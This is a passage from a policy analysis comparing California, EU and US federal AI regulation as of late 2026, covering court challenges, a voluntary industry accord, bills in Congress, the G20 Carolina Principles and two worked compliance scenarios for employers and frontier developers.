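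Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law let people post satirical deepfakes only with a label in a prescribed format (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling purpose but found that the state had less restrictive ways to do it (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content," he wrote (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

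The AB 2013 case matters more for AI developers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that this ruling does not establish that the law is constitutional. The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) gives a schedule for written arguments that runs to late July.

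California argues that AB 2013 regulates only commercial speech, because the summaries give consumers facts for choosing between AI products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Courts are generally more willing to let governments require factual statements from sellers than to let them limit political speech. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with California, its ruling will also help SB 1050, which requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. A ruling for xAI could encourage challenges to many of the state's disclosure rules, including SB 53's.

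SB 976 concerns recommendation algorithms on social media rather than generative AI. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge compared personalised feeds to a "mirror" of users' own interests and held that they are not free speech. The ruling could help California defend AB 1709, the 2026 law on addictive features for under-16s.

If other companies sue just before a law takes effect, as xAI did, the first big court tests of the 2026 laws will come around January and July 2027.

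On 15 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The White House framework would let states keep enforcing consumer-protection law, which could cover the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The claim about how OpenAI develops and tests its models would be closer to what the White House wants to reserve for the federal government.

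### The federal case against Colorado's law

Colorado's AI act was apparently the first state AI law that the Justice Department tried to invalidate under the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The act aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, and it was the only state AI law that Trump singled out in the order. xAI sued to invalidate it on 9 April 2026, and the department asked to join the case on 24 April.

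The Justice Department argued against Colorado's act under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to treat people equally. It did not argue that federal law preempted the act. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected groups such as races or sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

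Colorado changed course before any court decided whether this was right. Jenner & Block reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until a judge ruled on the company's request to block it. Legislators then drafted a replacement bill that would take effect in January 2027 and would not require bias audits, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

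The same argument would be harder to use against most of California's new laws, because requiring a person to review a dismissal or a company to label an advertisement does not require anyone to balance results between groups. SB 503, which covers biased results from clinical decision tools, is probably the closest to Colorado's act. The department would more likely challenge SB 53 as compelled speech, a theory Manatt expected it to try.

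### The voluntary review of new models

Everything the federal government asks of AI developers is voluntary, including the pre-release review of advanced models that Trump promised in a June 2026 executive order. His administration has faced criticism for keeping the details private, according to MLex (2026).

Keeping some tests secret may be justified, since publishing a method for finding dangerous capabilities could help people misuse them. But outsiders also cannot tell which models officials must see, what counts as a failure, or what happens if a company releases a model that officials consider dangerous. OpenAI's participation does not show whether the review ever changes a release.

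### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists three of its commitments. Each company would maintain "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, the problem behind the summer's incidents.

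Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, though a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have outside audits might still be sued under ordinary consumer law for misleading consumers.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. Maxwell reported Newsom as saying that what he had heard from Washington "should scare the hell out of everybody".

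The commitment to outside audits still matters because it is close to what Illinois will require and what California's SB 813 makes available. The signatories also accepted that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which makes it harder for them to argue later that such audits are impractical. But the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so the accord may have changed little in the short term.

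### Bills in Congress and the midterm elections

The most developed federal proposals are in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make frontier developers report on safety incidents and on how they reduce risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent organisations to audit the development of large models. Dunne sees the draft as a federal version of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

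In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency and third-party audits from frontier developers. According to MLex, it would also preempt state laws that place "new substantive obligations" on those developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Its preemption is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium's and would probably leave California's laws on workplaces, toys and customer service alone. Its effect on SB 53 and the Illinois audit law would depend largely on what counts as "new". The bill had not advanced by September.

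In the Senate, Republican Marsha Blackburn circulated a broader draft in March, two days before the White House framework. Her draft mostly reflects the framework's priorities, but differs on copyright and developers' liability and would repeal Section 230, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Section 230 blocked California's AB 2655, so repealing it could revive that law, even though the draft is meant to limit state AI laws.

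Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new majority can set the agenda and hold hearings, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A federal AI law therefore still needs support from both parties, so a compromise like Obernolte and Trahan's is more plausible than a bare moratorium or a strict law without preemption.

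### The case for and against a national standard

Newsom, OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House all want Congress to set national rules, but not all of them want the same kind. A federal *floor* sets minimum duties and lets states add more, while a federal *ceiling* stops states from going further. The White House wants a ceiling in many areas. Newsom seems to want a floor. When he signed the audit laws, he said that AI demands action "from every level of government".

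Supporters of a single standard point to the 145 AI-related laws that states passed in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to S&P Global. According to the executive order, 50 different systems are hardest on start-ups, which cannot afford a legal team for each state. Models are also usually sold in every state, so one state's rules can affect customers in all the others. National security is another reason for a single standard, because a federal agency can handle classified information about weapons and cyberattacks better than 50 state offices can.

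Opponents of preemption reply that it has so far come without adequate federal rules to replace the state rules it removes. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute said that AI companies were operating "with impunity" and that even hair salons have to meet basic safety rules. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, noted that seat belt requirements started as state laws, which suggests that states can test an idea before Congress adopts it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects states to keep acting while Congress does not.

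The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier models than it might seem from the number of laws. According to Dunne, the California, New York and Illinois laws form a coherent system, with shared scope, definitions and core duties. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as companies did with the EU's privacy law.

The case for one national standard is strongest for testing and reporting on frontier models, because the risks cross state lines and few companies are involved. It is weaker for rules on dismissals, medical care or toys, which states have long regulated in their own ways. Congress would reduce protection if it preempted state rules before agreeing on federal ones.

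### American pressure on Brussels

Only the EU's institutions can amend the AI Act, and only its courts can annul it, but Washington can penalize the EU economically for keeping its rules. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden American commerce. If it finds one, it can respond with tariffs, fees or restrictions on foreign services.

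The Trump administration has linked trade to European digital rules several times. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in Brussels that Washington could ease steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. In December, the Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the AI developer Mistral. These disputes were mainly about online platforms, competition and digital taxes, but the AI Act affects many of the same American companies.

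Any effect Washington has had on the AI Act is hard to prove. The AI Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk systems, which Washington would have welcomed. But the Commission tied the delay to missing technical standards, and it proposed the change several days before Lutnick made his offer. Earlier American pressure may have contributed, along with complaints from European businesses.

The parts of the AI Act that matter most to American developers remain in place. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, and the Commission has used its new powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic even though it could expect American objections.

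Washington also tries to stop other countries from copying the EU, as it did at Chapel Hill. If few other countries adopt similar laws, companies have less reason to treat the EU's requirements as a worldwide standard.

The EU and the United States are still cooperating while Washington applies pressure. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU is working on its own plan for testing advanced models before release and giving trusted partners access to them. She said it is discussing the subject with the other members of the G7, a group of large advanced economies that includes the United States. If the EU simplifies its rules further, that alone will not show that Washington forced it to, because the Commission has its own reasons for wanting simpler rules.

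## Where the three approaches conflict and where they agree

US officials presented the Carolina Principles as an alternative to European regulation, and the White House wants Congress to override many state AI laws. The texts conflict less than the speeches about them suggest. The table below compares California's SB 947, SB 1119 and SB 813, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, with three clauses of the Principles. In six of the twelve comparisons, the measure does what the G20 ministers recommended. In two it conflicts with their advice, and in four a lawyer could argue either side.

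### The laws against three Carolina clauses

In the table, "conflicts" means that a law does something the relevant clause of the Principles discourages governments from doing. This is not a breach, because the Principles are voluntary and heavily qualified.

| | Use existing sector rules (III.1) | Regulate only novel gaps (III.2) | Set results and leave methods open (III.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947, on dismissal by software | Complies: the Labor Commissioner enforces it like other workplace laws | Either way: the human review is new, but some prohibitions repeat existing law | Conflicts: it prescribes a review and a notice and sets no level of accuracy |
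| SB 1119, on children's companion chatbots | Either way: ordinary prosecutors enforce it, but it creates a separate code for one product | Complies: chatbots that simulate relationships with children are new | Either way: it combines "reasonable measures" with fixed time limits |
| SB 813, on voluntary auditors | Complies: it leaves every sector's rules in place | Complies: companies gain no duty, and the state must limit duplication | Complies: auditors propose their own methods |
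| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Conflicts: one new office supervises models across all sectors | Either way: the duties on systemic risk fill a gap, but the copyright duty overlaps with existing law | Complies: providers choose how to assess and reduce risks |

SB 947's first prohibition overlaps most clearly with older law. According to the final text on GovBuddy, an employer may not use software to violate labor, safety or civil rights laws, which employers already had to obey. The human review requirement has less precedent in older law. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so no general employment law required them to check a computer's recommendation first.

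A performance-based version of SB 947 might set a maximum share of wrong recommendations and let employers decide how to stay below it. But that would require an agreed test of when a dismissal is wrong, and there isn't one. The conflict therefore comes as much from the limits of clause III.4 as from the law.

SB 1119 has the same difficulty because there is no standard measure of a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot. The legislature used time limits instead, which are easy to check but crude. One provision closely follows clause III.1 by preserving the existing sector regulator's role. It requires operators to prevent a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child, but exempts products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices, according to GovBuddy.

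SB 813 passes all three tests because it requires so little. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that it fills a gap because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office. The same gap would have justified a compulsory law, which the clauses do not rule out either.

The AI Act does conflict with clause III.1, but the EU can respond by citing clause III.3, which covers cases that existing frameworks do not fit, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any single sector.

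Clause III.2 concerns "any new regulation", but the AI Act dates from 2024. The relevant clause for older laws is III.5, in which the G20 ministers aim to update rules that no longer suit the technology in use. The EU had amended the AI Act two months before the meeting. California's laws are closer to the new regulation the ministers had in mind, because Newsom signed all of them after the text was final.

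### An employer that uses software to choose whom to dismiss

Suppose a company runs call centers in Sacramento and Dublin. Its software scores agents on call length and customer ratings, then recommends dismissing the five lowest scorers at each site, and the managers nearly always agree.

| | California from 1 July 2027 | EU until 2 December 2027 | EU from 2 December 2027 | G20 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
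| May software decide alone? | No | Generally no, under the GDPR | Generally no, and the AI Act also requires human oversight | No rule |
| Whom must the company tell? | The dismissed employee, with the decision | Employees, if the decision is fully automated | Workers and their representatives, before it uses the system | Nobody |
| What can the employee ask for? | A description of the data used | Their own data and, for automated decisions, human review | An explanation of the software's role as well | Nothing |
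| Must the software pass checks before sale? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who enforces the rules? | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Data protection authorities and courts | AI Act authorities as well | Nobody |
| Largest standard penalty | $500 per violation | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same, plus fines under the AI Act | None |

California's SB 947 requires a company that relied "primarily" on the software to have a person corroborate each recommendation. Managers who nearly always agree with the scores would find it hard to deny that they relied primarily on the software. The company has to give notice only when it dismisses the worker, although the state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions may require larger companies to give notice earlier.

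In Dublin, the company already has duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the employee can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. That test is close to California's "primarily", so having a manager simply approve the software's list may not be enough to avoid the rules in either place.

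The AI Act adds little to this until December 2027, apart from its bans on practices such as reading employees' emotions. The high-risk rules, which the AI Omnibus postponed by 16 months, will then apply to employment, among other areas, as BISI's *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* explains. Software suppliers will have to assess their product's risks, make human oversight possible, maintain a quality management system and report serious incidents, according to the summary of the Act in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of rules on AI safety. They must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements.

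The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives employers duties. They must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, keep the system's logs, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system. Newsom objected to roughly the same kind of advance notice when he vetoed SB 7 in 2025. The EU and California agree that a person should oversee the system, but they disagree about whether workers should be told about it before anyone loses a job.

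California's SB 947 starts five months before the AI Act's high-risk rules. In the meantime, national employment law also protects European workers. Irish employers, for example, generally need fair grounds to dismiss someone with at least a year's service.

The EU could also loosen one of these protections while it introduces the others. One part of the European Commission's November 2025 omnibus package amended the AI Act, and the other would change the GDPR, as Lawfare explains. According to Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), the package would allow fully automated decisions in more circumstances, including decisions to dismiss a worker. The extent of the GDPR changes was not yet settled in June 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026).

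The G20 text gives no rights to the agents at either site. It would support both California's choice of an existing labor agency as the enforcer and a government's decision that existing dismissal law is enough.

The company could use one procedure at both sites, telling staff about the software in advance, having a trained manager examine evidence beyond the scores, and explaining each decision in writing. That would cover most of what both places require, but it would give the Sacramento staff more than SB 947 does. A company that wants to spend less can easily run two procedures, because it knows where each employee works.

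### A frontier developer that releases one model in both markets

A second company earns $2 billion a year and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 computing operations and releases it in California and the EU in the spring of 2027.

The model's training compute exceeds both thresholds. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 starts at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally have the EU's extra duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

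The EU code and SB 53 both cover biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU code adds harmful manipulation, and SB 53 adds serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, such as extortion. SB 53 covers only catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

| What the company must do | California | EU | Could one document serve both? |
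|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how it manages severe risks | Publish a framework | Send a framework to the AI Office | Largely |
| Report on the new model | Publish a report by the release date | Send a report to the AI Office before release | Partly: the EU report is more detailed |
| Summarise the training data | Publish a summary | Publish a summary in the EU's format | Partly |
| Report serious incidents | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | The evidence could, but the reports are separate |
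| Report risks from using its own models internally | Send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | No matching quarterly report | No |
| Arrange outside scrutiny | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part; audits are voluntary | Have outsiders evaluate the model, with some exceptions | Partly: California's report can describe the EU evaluation |
| Mark AI-generated media | Hidden disclosures in images, video and audio | Machine-readable marks, including in text | Largely, for images, video and audio |
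| Answer regulators' questions | Respond if the Attorney General investigates | Reply to the AI Office's requests for information | Partly |

The EU and California approaches overlap most on safety frameworks. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give their frameworks to the AI Office, while SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and to cover models they use only internally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company subject to both could write one framework covering every risk listed in either the Code or SB 53, send the full version to the AI Office and publish a version without confidential security details.

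This approach is legally risky because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. If the company publishes the promises it made to the AI Office, California's Attorney General can enforce those too. The company's lawyers may prefer a shorter public version with fewer commitments, even though one full document would be cheaper to maintain.

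In California, the public sees a summary of the company's risk assessments for a model and their results. In the EU, the AI Office receives a fuller report, which describes the model's design and justifies the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable. The company has to publish a summary of that report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Europeans can therefore learn from Californian documents some of what the EU's own process keeps confidential about a model.

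Incidents are harder to handle with one document. Under the Code of Practice, the deadline depends on what happened:

- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

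If thieves copied the model without hurting anyone, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five days. California would not normally require a report unless the theft led to harm. But SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, whereas the four EU deadlines are for breaches and actual harm. The company could keep the evidence for both authorities in a single internal file, but it would have to check the incident against each definition separately.

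From January 2027, New York and Illinois shorten the timetable by requiring reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. The yearly audits in Illinois, which start in 2028, check whether a developer followed its own procedures, while an outside evaluation under the EU code tests the model itself. A clean audit could therefore support the company's answers to the AI Office but could not replace the evaluation. The code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with the model.

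California's laws allow some reuse of this work. SB 1119 accepts a risk assessment or audit that a company completed under another law if the assessment or audit is substantially similar in scope, and the GovBuddy text of SB 813 directs the state agency to avoid duplicating work where practicable. Neither provision is limited to work done under California law.

Companies can reuse evidence across frameworks more easily than they can get one regulator to accept another's approval. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) maps the AI Act against two voluntary frameworks, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. It finds that a company can use the same controls and records for all three, but that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not prove compliance with the Act. Only the EU's harmonised standards, once adopted, will create a presumption of compliance.

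The Carolina Principles add nothing to the company's list, and the federal government's review of new models is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both the EU and Californian rules as transparency requirements and says it is too early to judge their effect on companies' practices or on harm.

### Virkkunen's case for convergence

Henna Virkkunen argued in Chapel Hill that Europe and the United States reach similar safeguards in different ways. "In Europe, we have regulation in advance," she said, while American rules often come from court cases, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. She also pointed to hundreds of state-level rules. Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech* (2026) likewise describes her as playing down the regulatory differences.

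California and the EU both require frontier developers to have a framework, report on each new model and report serious incidents, even though their regulators have never agreed on a common text.

Her description of the American route is too narrow. SB 947 and SB 1119 also regulate in advance, since they set duties before any court finds that anyone was harmed. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI fits her account better, because the state is using general consumer law to challenge how the company develops and tests its models.

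The Next Web cites Meta's August 2026 settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the company agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement costs Meta $12.19 billion over ten years. SB 1119 sets the same two-hour limit as the default for companion chatbots, and the two limits came within weeks of each other. The AI Act contains no such limit. On this point American rules are more specific than European ones, although Europe is usually seen as the stricter regulator.

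How rules are made still matters, even where the rules are similar. A settlement binds only the company that signed it and usually follows years of alleged harm. The AI Act binds every provider it covers, including those that nobody has sued. That is a serious advantage for risks such as a biological attack, where compensation afterwards would be of little use. However, the attorneys general won billions of dollars, while the AI Office has yet to impose a fine.

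Virkkunen has also tried to persuade Washington that cooperation would help American companies. According to Digital Journal, she said joint work on regulations and standards would make it easier for them to operate globally, and noted that Instagram had more users in Europe than in the United States.

### The case that Europe is different in kind

US officials reject the comparison. Michael Kratsios told the G20 meeting that governments need not start from scratch each time a new technology appears, Geo News reported. On this view, the AI Act wrongly regulates AI itself, when existing law already covers most of its uses. President Trump has since gone further by rejecting global AI regulation, Euronews reported on 19 November (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

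The AI Office can demand access to a model and, in extreme cases, take it off the EU market. California's AI laws give no state agency an equivalent power, though the expert report that Newsom commissioned recommends one for emergencies. The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. An American developer that disagrees with officials about a model's safety can therefore still release it in the United States, but risks a recall in Europe.

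Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess it and report to the AI Office, but does not have to wait for permission to release it. Even for high-risk systems, the manufacturer can often declare for itself that the product meets the rules. Elon Musk's claim, reported by Axios, that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal" is therefore overstated.

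Dunne compares the AI Act with the Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Both follow the usual pattern of product safety law. They define the product and who is responsible for it, require checks before it reaches the market, and make companies report serious incidents. Dunne considers the American draft more onerous because it would require an independent assessment. Dunne acknowledges that the comparison is limited because general-purpose AI resembles a service more than a product. The draft is also not law, so it shows only that some members of Congress want similar rules.

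Musk also said that EU policy "inhibits progress". Developers do have to pay for the assessments and documents that regulation requires, and a small company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, accepts that regulation can favour large firms but finds no convincing evidence that it explains Europe's weakness in technology, mainly because the weakness came first. Europe's share of global spending on high-tech research fell from 22 percent in 2003 to 18 percent in 2013. The GDPR did not apply until 2018, and the AI Act came later still.

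Bruegel's other example is China, whose government requires companies to train chatbots on approved information and strictly controls content. Even so, in March 2026 Bruegel estimated that China's best models were only about two months behind American ones. Investment and energy prices may matter more than rules. From 2013 to 2024, private investment in AI totaled $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries. In 2024, industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in the EU as in China.

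These figures weaken the claim that regulation caused the gap, but they do not show that the AI Act costs nothing. Europe's rules could still make an existing problem worse, and investment figures up to 2024 cannot show the effect of duties that began in 2025. China's rules also serve different purposes, so its success is weak evidence about the cost of European safety reports.

The US government also had a commercial interest in lighter rules abroad. Geo News noted that nearly all of the world's biggest AI companies are American and want either less regulation or a role in writing it. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said Chinese progress had made it more urgent for Washington to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". Lighter rules abroad would help with that whether or not they also increased innovation.

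### Whether companies will use one standard everywhere

Differences between governments matter less if companies apply the strictest rules in every market. When the EU sets those rules, the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making separate products. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law.

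The GDPR produced both forms of the Brussels effect. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards globally, and it inspired California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020 (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). Two conditions for the de facto form are that companies cannot easily leave the European market and cannot easily sell different versions of their products in Europe and elsewhere.

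The second condition helps to predict what will happen with AI:

- A developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so it makes sense to test it once to the strictest standard. Risk frameworks, security measures and safety tests are the likeliest candidates for a single global version.
- Chatbot settings are easy to divide. A company can switch on SB 1119's time limits for children in California and leave them off elsewhere.
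- Dismissal procedures are easier still, because the employer knows where each person works.

There is little early evidence of a Brussels effect from the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of AI providers. It found that GDPR terms were still common but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only the French company Mistral referred to the Act explicitly, in a supplemental document. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the Act's main duties for model providers concern safety, copyright and technical documents, which do not belong in a privacy policy. Those duties had also applied for only about three months when the study appeared.

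Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. An article for CEPA, a US think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that only Peru already had AI laws modelled on Europe's. South Korea has since partly followed the EU's approach with a law that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as covering "high-impact" AI in critical sectors.

Crum thinks another theory, *experimentalist governance*, suits AI better. Each government tries its own rules, watches the results elsewhere and copies what seems to work, so no single government sets the standard. Crum expects this partly because the risks of AI are so uncertain, and partly because the AI Act is procedural and open-ended. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks but doesn't specify in advance what a safe model looks like, which gives other countries less to copy directly.

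American states have behaved much as this theory predicts. California required frameworks and incident reports, New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added compulsory audits. Newsom's experts then recommended independent testing for California. Dunne thinks the first three laws were deliberately coordinated, though the sequence does not prove that each state learned from the one before. If the theory is right, the likely result is overlapping rules that no single government will have written, with the EU as an important influence but not the only one.

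### Whether both sides are deregulating

Competition for investment could also explain any convergence. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party, argues that this competition is leading both the United States and the EU to retreat from regulation. It cites Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and the Commission's omnibus proposals, which more than 120 civil society groups had called "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history".

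The two retreats may be connected. Another CEPA article, from 2025, discussed whether American policy was drawing Brussels towards a pause in the AI Act, a possible "Washington effect". Bruegel wrote that the omnibus plan would bring the EU closer to the approach the United States generally favours. But moving in the same direction does not show that one side influenced the other, and European companies and politicians had themselves asked for simpler rules.

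Shaping Tomorrow describes a rollback of EU rules, but also sets out the objection that the EU postponed them without abandoning them. The European Parliament maintains that the final deal kept the AI Act's main provisions, and the same amendments banned "nudification" apps. *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the Parliament by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes. Combining two forms, for example, saves a company work without taking anything from the public, while letting software dismiss people in more circumstances reduces a protection.

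By this test, the charge that Europe is deregulating is partly right. The AI Omnibus removes safeguards for 16 months. The proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would be more serious because they would not expire.

Rules for frontier models, however, have grown on both sides of the Atlantic since the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung article appeared. The AI Office has gained its enforcement powers and used the first of them, Illinois has made audits compulsory, and Newsom has signed most of California's AI bills. The federal government has opposed many state rules, but even its voluntary review lets officials examine some models before release. Meanwhile, Europe has delayed its rules for the software that employers, schools and banks use to judge people.
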